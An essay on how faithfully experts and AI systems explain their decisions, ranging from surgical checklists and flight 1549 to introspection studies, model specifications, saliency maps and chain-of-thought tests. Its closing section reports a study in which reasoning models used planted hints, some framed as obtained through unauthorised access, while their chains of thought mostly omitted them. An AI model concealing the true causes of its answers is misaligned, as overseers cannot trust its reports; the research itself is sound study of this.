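Medicine borrowed the checklist from aviation, and two large studies of surgical checklists seem to contradict each other. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed patients at eight hospitals in eight cities worldwide before and after the hospitals introduced the WHO checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations performed before 101 hospitals introduced checklists with a similar number performed afterward. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could easily produce, and complications hardly changed.

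The results may differ partly because Ontario's patients were already at much lower risk, so the checklist had less to improve. The study by Haynes and colleagues also had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement it found may have had other causes. The Ontario result is compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with a halving.

Another possibility is that surgical teams did not always follow the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it for almost every operation, but these were self-reports, and a nurse can tick a box without anyone having stopped to confirm anything. Haynes and colleagues, whose study made the checklist famous, measured whether teams carried out six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in time, as well as patient outcomes. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so 43% still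 missed at least one step. A form that records full compliance is weak evidence of what a surgical team did, and it doesn't show why they operated.

Researchers can test whether shared training leads to shared decisions by giving many doctors the same case. Elmore and colleagues (2015) did this in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. They gave 60 slides each to 115 American pathologists who interpreted breast biopsies in their normal work, then compared their diagnoses with those a panel of three experts agreed on. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time overall. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it.

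All 115 pathologists had qualified in the same specialty and knew the same textbook criteria. They almost always agreed on invasive cancer, so "she was trained to recognise it" is a fair explanation of that diagnosis. But they disagreed more about atypia, and training doesn't explain why one pathologist saw it and another didn't, because the same explanation would apply to both.

The test was harder than real work in some ways. The pathologists saw one slide per case and couldn't ask a colleague, which many of them would do with a borderline biopsy. Even the three experts all agreed on only 75% of the cases before they conferred, which suggests that the criteria themselves leave room for judgement.

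Some of the variation is within each doctor. Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 of the pathologists look at the same slides again at least nine months later. The pathologists repeated their diagnosis in 92% of the cases they had first called invasive cancer, but in only 53% of those they had first called atypia. A complete description of a pathologist's training would be the same on both occasions. An individual's past judgements might predict decisions better, and policy capturing fits a statistical model to them. But even that can't predict a doctor who would give a different answer to the same slide next year.

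### Flight 1549 and its checklist

The captain and first officer of flight 1549 were experienced, recently checked and, according to the NTSB, excellent. They also had a checklist whose title exactly matched their emergency. A real emergency is therefore unlikely to favour the argument from training much more than this one does.

Airbus had written the checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet because its aeroplanes spend most of their time at high altitude, but the birds struck at about 2,800 feet. The checklist had three parts over three pages, and the crew completed most of the first part, about a third of the total.

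| Checklist item | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Switch on engine ignition | The captain had already done it from memory |
| Thrust levers to idle | Done, about 50 seconds after the bird strike |
| Fly at 300 knots to restart the engines | Impossible at that height and speed |
| Determine a landing strategy | The captain considered LaGuardia and Teterboro and chose the river |
| If there is no restart, switch both engines off, wait 30 seconds, switch them on | The first officer switched off only the right engine at first, because the left seemed to be giving some power. He wasn't sure he had waited 30 seconds |
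| Later in the list: start the auxiliary power unit | The captain started it about 10 seconds after the bird strike, before he asked for the checklist |
| Part 3: set flaps 3 before ditching | The crew never reached this part. The captain chose flaps 2 |

The auxiliary power unit is a small extra engine that supplies electricity. Starting it early kept the aeroplane's computerised protection against stalling fully working. The NTSB called this step critical and concluded that the crew would never have reached it if they had followed the checklist in order. Training explains why the captain knew what the unit was for, but someone predicting his actions from the checklist's order would have expected him not to start it.

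He said he chose not to extend the flaps further because he thought it would hardly have lowered the stalling speed and would have added drag. He also wanted to keep enough energy to raise the nose and slow the descent just before touching the water. The NTSB thought this reasonable and consistent with the little guidance there was, though it noted that flaps 3 would have let him fly more slowly.

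The relevant step on the checklist was to determine the most appropriate place for a forced landing or ditching. The captain followed it when he chose the river, but he would have followed it equally well by choosing LaGuardia, so the step doesn't explain his choice.

The captain's own account explains the decision better. He told investigators that before committing to a runway, he would have needed to be sure that he wouldn't land short or long, that he could line up with the runway and stay on it, and that he could come down gently enough not to collapse the landing gear and start a fire. Turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had then found he couldn't reach it, there would have been nowhere else to land. He judged that Teterboro was too far away and that the river was long, wide and smooth enough to land on. The first officer separately remembered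 both airports as out of reach.

The cockpit recording, in which the captain gives up first LaGuardia and then Teterboro, fits this account. The sequence also resembles the recognition-primed pattern of taking one option at a time and dropping it when it looks flawed, except that he had the river in mind as a fallback while he was still asking about an airport. One of the German pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason for a decision in a much calmer situation. He had landed at an airport on his route instead of flying on to Hanover, where traffic might have delayed him until he had no choice but to stay. Keeping options open appears to be a rule of thumb among pilots, which makes the captain's choice easier to understand but does not determine it.

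The captain's simulator training barely covered this situation. US Airways taught the failure of both engines once, in initial training. The exercise started at 25,000 feet, and the crew restarted an engine in every session. None of the A320 operators that the NTSB contacted practised the failure of both engines at low altitude. US Airways taught ditching in a classroom, from a checklist that assumed at least one working engine. The captain said that his training "absolutely" helped, and he credited a set of priorities: keep control of the aeroplane, manage the situation, and land as soon as the situation permits. But a captain who tried to reach LaGuardia and crashed into Manhattan could have been following the same priorities.

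Simulator runs partly justify the decision not to try for a runway. Pilots who knew what was coming and turned for an airport at once landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts. When one pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem, the attempt failed. Because this was a single run, it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. But even with no delay, a success rate of 8 in 15 would make trying for a runway a poor choice over a crowded city.

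The written procedure also called for a touchdown with the nose at about 11 degrees and the least possible vertical speed, which is very hard for pilots to achieve. In 12 usable simulator attempts at a shallow touchdown, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot, managed it. The others hit the water at angles much like flight 1549's. Because most pilots can't carry out this part of the procedure, it doesn't predict what they will do.

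The captain believed he had held the best gliding speed until he put the flaps out, and a safe margin above the minimum after that. But the flight data show that the aeroplane was at or slightly below its minimum approach speed for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it over the last 200 feet. The NTSB put this down partly to stress and an overload of tasks. His mistake was about how he flew, so it doesn't discredit his reasons for choosing the river, but it does show that a careful and honest expert can misreport his own flying.

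The NTSB asked for a new checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and for exits in long checklists so that a crew below a certain height can skip to the items that matter. These changes would fix this particular problem. In 1998, a fire brought down Swissair flight 111 about 20 minutes after the crew detected it, and the checklist they tried to use would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. Procedures tend to improve by covering the last accident, so they explain behaviour better in emergencies that have happened before than in new ones.

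### Published specifications for machines

Developers of language models have begun to publish documents that resemble an airline's operating manual. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. If a manual could serve as a global explanation of a pilot's decisions, one of these documents might do the same for a chatbot's, and users wouldn't need to understand the network.

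The comparison needs care because "manual" covers two kinds of document in aviation. The description of an automatic landing system sets out how engineers built it. Ong and colleagues note that such systems come with stated limits, for instance on crosswind, and that pilots are not allowed to use them outside those limits. Because engineers wrote both the system and its description, the system behaves as described unless there is a software error. A procedure for pilots describes how the airline wants them to behave, and the airline trains them to follow it but can't be sure they will. A model specification is the second kind of document. The developer writes down the intended behaviour and trains the network towards it, but the network may not have learned it. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can make generative AI keep within limits as clear as those of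 an automatic landing system.

The specification has the same limits as the pilot's manual. It can't cover everything users will ask, and parts of it deliberately leave the decision open. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to laying down strict rules, and it keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions. That may well be the right way to train a model, just as it may be right to train pilots in priorities, but it makes the document a better guide to what the model will consider than to what it will answer. If a specification requires a medical chatbot to be both helpful and careful, a reader still can't tell what the chatbot will say to a man with vague chest discomfort who would rather not go to hospital.

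Researchers have started to measure how well language models follow their developers' published guidelines. For *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) generated prompts to test more than 100 statements from these guidelines and used language models to judge the answers of 16 models from six developers. They found shortfalls in compliance of up to 20%. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports giving 12 leading models over 300,000 generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. In a check of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, requests that produced strong disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely as others to produce frequent violations.

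They also asked three language models to judge whether answers complied, and the judges agreed only moderately. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judges, and some probably arises because the text is unclear about what counts as compliance, much as the criteria for atypia are unclear about what counts as atypia. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and newer ones may do better or worse.

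Comparing these figures with the under 1% for pilots doesn't show that machines are less disciplined, because Berman watched ordinary flights, most of which consisted of easy steps, whereas the researchers looked for hard cases. The unstable approach is a closer match to their tests because following the rule there also means sacrificing something else of value, and pilots followed it 3% of the time.

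One clear advantage of the machine is that its adherence is easier to measure. An audit of pilots needs a trained observer in the cockpit, the crew's consent and years of flights. Klinect's organisation began collecting its audits in 1996. A tester can run a model on 10,000 variations of a case in an afternoon, including rare and dangerous ones, and repeat the test after every update. Doctors are assessed less than either pilots or models. Ong and colleagues observe that hardly anyone measures doctors' performance against a benchmark after they pass their specialty examinations. One of the few exceptions they name is the people who grade eye photographs in the UK's diabetic screening programme.

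A developer could therefore measure and publish how often its model follows each part of its specification, with separate figures for the hard cases. Readers would then know when they could use the specification to predict the model's behavior. Airlines could in principle do the same for their procedures, but they collect the audits on a promise of confidentiality, and pilots might refuse to take part without it.

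## How accurately experts report their own reasons

When no procedure settles a decision, the obvious way to learn an expert's reasons is to ask. The argument for holding people and machines to one standard rests on the assumption that the expert's answer will often be wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption, first with shoppers and students and later with doctors.

### Stockings, cords and switched photographs

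Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

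They also discuss an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. After they had struggled for several minutes, he casually set one cord moving. People typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped them. Some people had also watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had helped.

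Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead to it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone who prefers a pair of stockings because of its place on a table may therefore cite the quality of the knit, which is a more plausible reason. People's explanations are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

If this theory is correct, someone who took no part in an experiment should give the same explanations as the people who did. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with women who read an application for a counselling job. Versions of the application differed in five details, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each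 detail had influenced them. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed how such details would influence their own judgment. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Quality | Participants' reports against the true effects | Participants' reports against observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
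| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, and the observers were just as accurate about it. In the other rows, both groups made much the same mistakes.

The correlations make this evidence look stronger than it is. Each is based on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail. Averages can also hide accurate reports. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both reported this correctly, their effects and their reports would cancel out. Critics later objected to the statistics, reanalysed the data and found that participants did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to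 avoid looking silly.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives a false reason. Peters uses follow-ups to this experiment to defend human explanations. Each of 120 people chose between the two faces in 15 pairs of photographs of women. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the other one before asking for reasons. People noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked very different.

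The explanations for the switched faces were about as long, detailed and confident as those for faces people had chosen. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so that feature can't have been the reason for their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman cited her smile. So people occasionally gave part of their true reason even after the switch, but a listener could not have told from how an explanation sounded whether it was true.

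The people in these experiments were making quick choices that mattered little to them. If someone had told the captain of flight 1549 that he had chosen Teterboro, he would surely have noticed. But Nisbett and Wilson's account of when people misreport their reasons could easily apply to professionals. They expected people to overlook the order in which they judge things, the tone and posture of others, and things that fail to happen. A doctor may think a patient looks well because the previous three were very sick, or worry about a talkative patient because he has gone quiet. In either case, she might well cite his blood pressure as the reason. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, which matters for inquiries and lawsuits that question people months later.

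They accepted that people know a good deal about their own minds. We know better than anyone else what we were paying attention to, what we felt and what we intended. But on their view, we can't observe how these things combined to produce the decision.

### Thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the accuracy of a report depends on when people give it. Harries (1995) sets out their position in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis on British general practitioners (GPs). People who explain a decision afterwards have forgotten part of it and may fill the gaps with theories about themselves. Thinking aloud during the task is likely to be more accurate, because people report what they are attending to at that moment. Talking may slow them down, but Ericsson and Simon argued that it doesn't change how they reach the answer, as long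 as the instructions don't draw their attention to something they would otherwise have ignored.

The method shows what a person had in mind and in what order, and a researcher can then infer the reasoning. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people can't report processes that have become automatic, or acts of recognition that happen in a single step. This is a serious limitation with experts, because practice tends to make their work automatic and much of their skill seems to consist of recognising situations, as the fire commanders in Klein's interviews described. A junior doctor working through a list of possible diagnoses can describe many of her steps, while a consultant who recognises the condition at a glance may be able to report only the diagnosis.

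Thinking aloud can also interfere with the task. Harries cites an experiment by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks in which thinking aloud made people worse at solving problems that require sudden insight. In another, by Wilson and Schooler, people who analysed the reasons for their judgements agreed less with experts than people who just made the judgements. Some people also say more than others. When Elstein and colleagues had people think aloud about whether to prescribe a steroid, the transcripts ran from one sentence to three pages.

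Cockpit recordings provide something similar without an experiment, because they capture pilots talking to each other and to controllers as they fly. With the recording from flight 1549, investigators didn't have to rely on the captain's memory for the order in which he considered his options. But he was speaking to get things done and left out most of what he was thinking. Surgeons also talk while they operate, but usually nobody records them.

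### Policy capturing

Thinking aloud reveals what an expert attends to, but not how much weight the expert gives each factor. Researchers estimate these weights by policy capturing, which means fitting a statistical model to the expert's past judgements. They then compare the estimates with the weights the expert reports. The match between the two is called *self-insight*.

Take an invented doctor who decides how urgently patients with a chest infection need treatment:

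1. A researcher writes descriptions of 80 patients. Each patient either has or lacks four signs: low oxygen, fast breathing, confusion and fever. That gives 16 combinations, and each appears five times with different names and backgrounds.
2. The doctor reads all 80 descriptions and rates the urgency of each from 0 to 100.
3. The researcher finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings. Writing O, B, C and F for the four signs, each equal to 1 if the patient has the sign and 0 if not, the result is: urgency = 70 × O + 25 × B + 5 × C + 0 × F.
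4. The doctor, who hasn't seen this result, divides 100 points among the four signs according to how much she thinks each one influenced her.

The weights in step 3 are easy to interpret because the set of patients is balanced. The weight of 70 for low oxygen means she rated the 40 patients with low oxygen 70 points higher, on average, than the 40 without it.

| Sign | Weight she claims | Fitted weight |
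|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 40 | 70 |
| Fast breathing | 30 | 25 |
| Confusion | 20 | 5 |
| Fever | 10 | 0 |

She ranks the signs in the right order, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.93, but her claimed weights can still give a wrong prediction of whom she would treat first. Suppose one patient has only low oxygen and another has the other three signs. Her claimed weights give the first patient 40 points and the second 60, so a reader who believed them would expect her to treat the second patient first. Her fitted weights give them 70 and 30, so she would treat the first patient before the second.

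Whether this doctor has good self-insight therefore depends on the standard. Urgency scores calculated from her claimed weights would correlate 0.89 with the fitted equation's scores for the 80 patients. Equal weights for all four signs would give a correlation of 0.67, so her account is informative. It is also systematically wrong, because it spreads the influence too evenly and includes a sign that made no difference. Harries points out that researchers can read the same correlation as proof of insight because it is above zero, or as proof of poor insight because it is below 1.

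The weights the clinician says she uses are a global explanation of how she decides. Her local explanations might be more accurate. If she treats a patient with low oxygen and a fever urgently and says it was because of the oxygen, she is right. If she also cites the fever, one of her two reasons is unfaithful to how she decided, and the patient has no way to tell which one.

The fitted weights can also mislead, because they describe a pattern in the doctor's ratings and not how she reached them. Suppose a fever makes her more worried about confused patients and less worried about alert ones. If the two effects are equal, they cancel out and the equation gives fever a weight of 0, even though she uses it every time. Signs also tend to occur together in real patients, and if nearly everyone with low oxygen is also breathing fast, no statistical method can cleanly separate the two weights.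 Researchers avoid that problem by inventing the patients, but the doctors are then judging written descriptions instead of the people they normally see.

### Doctors' insight into their own judgements

Many of the early studies involved clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between the weights participants claimed to use and the weights fitted to their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all the studies had also found some agreement, which was almost the only evidence of accurate self-report they had found.

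Nisbett and Wilson suggested that clinicians and stockbrokers, who learn formal rules for weighing information, may simply be repeating those rules when they explain their judgements. To test this, they wanted researchers to ask each doctor what weights a colleague would use. If her guess about the colleague predicts her own judgements as well as her account of herself does, she has shown no special knowledge of her own mind. Whether she has such knowledge matters more to psychologists than to patients, who only need the explanation to be correct. But patients who hear a doctor's reasons may learn more about medical training than about that doctor.

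Kirwan and colleagues (1986) stated the conclusion of their well-known study in its title, *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*. Harries notes that they compared the doctors' accounts with simple benchmarks, such as a model that weights every sign equally. This comparison is useful because if a doctor's description predicts her judgements no better than equal weights do, we learn almost nothing from it about how she judges.

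Harries's own results for GPs were less discouraging. The doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients and said how likely they would be to prescribe a drug. Thirty-three doctors did the task on cholesterol-lowering drugs, 34 did one on preventing migraine and 12 did one on hormone replacement therapy. Each description contained 12 or 13 pieces of information, but on average only four had a detectable influence on a doctor's decisions. The weights the doctors claimed to give each item corresponded moderately well with the weights fitted to their decisions, though they overrated the importance of certain items. The smaller influences could have been real but missed because the statistics were too weak to detect them. Harries considered and rejected the explanation that the mismatch came from using too simple an equation.

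The doctors also agreed with each other more in what they said than in what they did, which casts some doubt on the idea that formal rules make experts accurate about themselves. Training may give doctors a shared picture of how a good doctor decides, and a doctor asked how she decides may partly describe that picture. Her description could leave out a lot, as a later experiment with 36 GPs shows. They prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs only to patients they considered at high risk of heart disease, so "she was at high risk" was a true reason for prescribing them. But some of the doctors withheld the drugs from certain high-risk patients because of other factors, such as smoking, and a patient told only about risk couldn't have known that.

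Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, investigated where doctors get their beliefs about what influences their decisions. They asked 30 GPs to decide whether to prescribe and recorded which pieces of information each one chose to see. These choices matched the weights the doctors said they gave each piece of information, but not the weights fitted to their actual decisions. The doctors seemed to know what they had looked at and to assume that it had affected their decisions. For example, a doctor might make this mistake if she checked every patient's temperature but never changed her mind because of it.

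This fits the views of Nisbett and Wilson and of Ericsson and Simon, who all accepted that people have some knowledge of what they attend to. An expert who says "I was looking at the oxygen and the breathing rate" is probably reporting accurately. If she says she made her decision because of the breathing rate, she is making a claim about cause and effect, which the studies of GPs suggest treating with more caution.

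Experts may know their own policies but be bad at putting them into numbers. Few doctors ever have to divide 100 points among symptoms. In studies around 1990, Reilly and Doherty found that students who couldn't state their weights accurately could often recognise a description of their own policy among descriptions of other people's. If doctors can do the same, the usual tests underestimate how well they know their own policies.

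Harries, Evans and Dennis tried this with 32 GPs, showing each a set of policies that included their own and their colleagues'. The GPs were no better at picking out the policies they had stated than the policies the researchers had calculated from their decisions. In a thesis, Harries rejected the suggestion that doctors have an insight they can't express. The students may have done better because their task was easier, or because they hadn't all learned the same account of how they ought to decide. Some doctors do have good self-insight, according to studies that Harries cites, but a hospital would have to capture its doctors' policies to find out which doctors do.

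### What experts leave out

An explanation can also fail because it is incomplete. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase Nisbett and Wilson reversed for their title, "Telling More Than We Can Know". An expert's explanation can be both wrong and incomplete, as when a surgeon gives a reason that played no part in a decision and leaves out others that did.

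*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark et al., 2012) reports a study in which trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing, into a damaged artery in the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, even though they could all perform the operation.

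The researchers compiled their full list of steps from a structured interview with one surgeon about the choices at every stage, and another surgeon approved it. Some of the 70% could therefore be differences in technique between surgeons. Describing a procedure in general also differs from explaining what happened in one operation, where the surgeon has a particular patient to remember. A description with gaps can be accurate in what it includes, but it misleads a listener who takes it to be complete, as a patient or a judge might.

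Good interviewers can recover some of what experts leave out of their accounts. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical Decision Method*, interviewed experienced nurses who cared for premature babies in intensive care. Such nurses sometimes realise that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the tests confirm it, and they may call this intuition. The interviewers asked each nurse to recall a real case and describe what she had noticed at each point. The nurses named specific signs, many of which weren't in the medical literature at the time.

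The nurses gave these interviews after they knew how the cases had ended, so their accounts have all the weaknesses of retrospective reports. A nurse might name a sign that she noticed only later, or one that seems sensible in hindsight. But a hospital can check whether babies who show these signs go on to develop infections more often than other babies. If they do, the hospital can justify acting on the signs and teach them to new nurses, even if it never finds out whether a nurse relied on them in a given case.

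The interviews also show that an expert who says "I just knew" may be able to explain more. The nurses had more to say when interviewers asked about a real baby and kept asking questions. Most patients and families don't have the time or training to do that, so the explanation they get is probably closer to the surgeons' unaided descriptions.

### Evidence that people can report accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent challenge to the pessimistic view. It examines choices between options that differ in several respects, such as homes with different rents, sizes and distances from work. In five studies, people made choices and then reported how they thought they had made them. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting model with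 the person's report. Others have since adapted this method to language models.

Their method allowed for people using different strategies as well as different weights. One person might accept a higher rent for a shorter journey, while another looks only at the rent. If researchers fitted a weighted equation to everyone, the second person's accurate description of her strategy could look wrong. Earlier studies may therefore have underestimated how accurately people report their reasons.

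The study found that people often know how they made such choices. Morris and colleagues also report that people described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. Nisbett and Wilson had said that only this greater accuracy would count as real awareness, because anyone can guess a plausible reason. By that standard, people seem to have some ability to introspect, at least about choices of this kind.

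The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Someone choosing a home knows that rent is a consideration and is asked how much it counted. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right were influenced by position, which nobody would name as a consideration. People could be fairly accurate about how they weigh the considerations they know about and still miss other influences. If so, Morris and colleagues have shown that self-reports can be right about what people knowingly weigh, but the influence of position, mood or the previous patient remains as hard to detect as before.

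It is harder to say why the GPs did only moderately well at a task that looks so similar. They had 12 or 13 items to keep track of, and people choosing between homes may have had fewer. Another possibility is that doctors, unlike people choosing a flat, are taught an official method and may describe that method instead of what they actually did. Admitting that they ignore an item they are supposed to use also means admitting a fault, whereas someone who doesn't care about the size of the kitchen has no reason to hide it from a researcher or from herself. None of these studies compared the same people on both kinds of task, so this remains a guess, but it suggests that findings about consumer choices shouldn't be applied directly to medicine.

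### NIST's verdict on human explanations

Phillips and colleagues called people's explanations of their own judgements "largely unreliable". Their opening examples are physicians, judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, who must all explain high-stakes decisions, but most of the evidence they cite for inaccuracy is about people outside these professions.

They cite ten works on whether people's explanations match their actual reasoning. One is Nisbett and Wilson's paper. Three are choice-blindness experiments, one using faces, one using jam and tea, and one using a survey of moral opinions. Others deal with choices under uncertainty or with which features people use to recognise a face. Only one is plainly about an expert's task, comparing faces for forensic identification. None examines a doctor explaining a diagnosis or a pilot explaining a diversion, and they don't cite the policy-capturing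 studies of doctors.

The NIST report discusses experts elsewhere, but in support of different claims. It cites work on medical diagnosis and forensic practice to support the idea that skills become harder to put into words as they become automatic. This is a reason to expect experts' explanations to be incomplete, but it doesn't show how often they are false. The report's discussion of forensic scientists is about whether jurors understand their evidence. The report also says that people, including experts, are generally poor at predicting their own accuracy, but a doctor can overestimate how often she is right and still know why she made a diagnosis.

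Phillips and colleagues also cite a finding that signs of a decision can appear in the brain up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of having decided. This would prove little about experts' explanations even if the participants had been surgeons, because they were choosing freely between two buttons with no reason to prefer either. And a decision that begins outside awareness can still have the cause that the person later gives. If a doctor's brain starts to settle on admitting a patient before she realises it, and does so because the patient's oxygen is low, then "the patient's oxygen was low" is a faithful explanation.

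The verdict also omits a qualification made by Nisbett and Wilson, its main source. They thought people would report their reasons accurately wherever their culture or profession clearly specifies which facts should lead to which response, especially if they get regular feedback. Their examples were university admissions officers and car mechanics. A pilot who breaks off a landing because the aeroplane is too fast is following such a rule, and there is a good chance the stated reason is the true one. But a pilot who lands from the same approach has no official reason to offer and may have to construct one.

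"Largely unreliable" therefore seems too strong for experts, or at least goes beyond the evidence NIST cites for it. The studies of doctors support a narrower criticism. They suggest that doctors know roughly what they looked at, but exaggerate how many things affected them and describe themselves as more alike than they are. The experiments on laypeople show that a confident, detailed reason may be false, and medical training does not obviously prevent this. There is much less evidence about pilots, since none of the studies of self-insight described here tested them.

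Investigators can use flight data to correct some of the mistakes in a pilot's account of his own flying, as they did after flight 1549. Hardly any hospitals keep a comparable record of how a doctor reached a diagnosis, so a doctor's mistaken account is more likely to go uncorrected.

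## How accurately machine explanations describe the machine

A computer can keep a complete record of how it reached a diagnosis, which no doctor can do. For a large neural network, though, that record is a list of billions of multiplications, and a patient who asked why the network recommended admitting her would learn nothing from it. People need an explanation they can understand, which may come from a separate program, from the model itself if it is a language model, or from researchers who examine the network and try to work out what happened. Any of these explanations can be convincing but wrong.

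### Heat maps and feature weights

A *saliency map* is a heat map that supposedly marks the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. Suppose a network reads a chest X-ray and outputs a score for pneumonia. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, makes a similar calculation at a late stage of the network, where each number summarises a patch of the image, so it marks smooth regions instead of scattered dots.

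When the input is a hospital record, an explanation tool gives each item in the record a share of the credit for the model's output. SHAP, one of the best-known tools, calculates these shares with a formula from game theory. It starts from a reference patient, switches to the real patient's details one at a time, and measures how much the output changes at each step. It then averages each item's effect over every possible order.

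Even a perfect calculation of this kind needs careful reading. In the admission score, the 72-year-old woman gets 2 points for low oxygen and 1 point for being over 65. The tool compares her with a patient who has none of the findings, then adds her findings one at a time. Whichever is added last brings her to 3 points and gets all the credit for the admission, so on average the two share the credit equally. But if the tool explains her points instead of the decision, oxygen gets twice as much credit as age. Both answers are correct, and a doctor looking at a bar chart may not know which one it shows.

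Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation of an opaque network's decision, so researchers need an indirect test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, starting at the output end, and drew the maps again. This erased what the network had learned, so any map that described that learning should have changed. Maps from plain gradients (the pixel-by-pixel method) and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. These two methods were largely tracing edges in the picture, which look sensible to a person whatever the network is doing.

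A method that passes this test may still be wrong, since a map can depend on the network and still misdescribe it. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lung. Besides randomising the networks, they checked whether the maps marked the abnormality and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one test. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that all seven methods they tested located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists, though Grad-CAM generally did better than the others.

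The location tests don't distinguish between two faults. If a map highlights the wrong part of the chest, the map may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong area. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported the second fault in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their networks did well on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and much worse on others, and saliency maps highlighted features such as the letters that technicians place on the film to mark left and right. A radiologist would have called those maps bad, but they were useful because they exposed the networks' fault.

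So a saliency map may be a decent way to form suspicions about what the network relies on. To check whether it relies on the letters on an X-ray, a tester can paint over them and see whether the score falls. But the score may fall only because the painted-over X-ray is unlike any image in the network's training data.

### The planted-hint test

Language models can give reasons in words. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, and reasoning models write a great deal of it. Unlike a heat map, which is made afterward, this text can be part of what causes the answer, because the model works out the answer partly from the text already written. Researchers have to test whether it is, and whether it includes the other causes.

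Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used planted hints for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The procedure is simple:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C, with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance.
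4. Read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The six kinds of hint included an answer hidden in the question's formatting data and a message that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access. Both models' chains mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Newer models have replaced both, and these rates may not apply to them.

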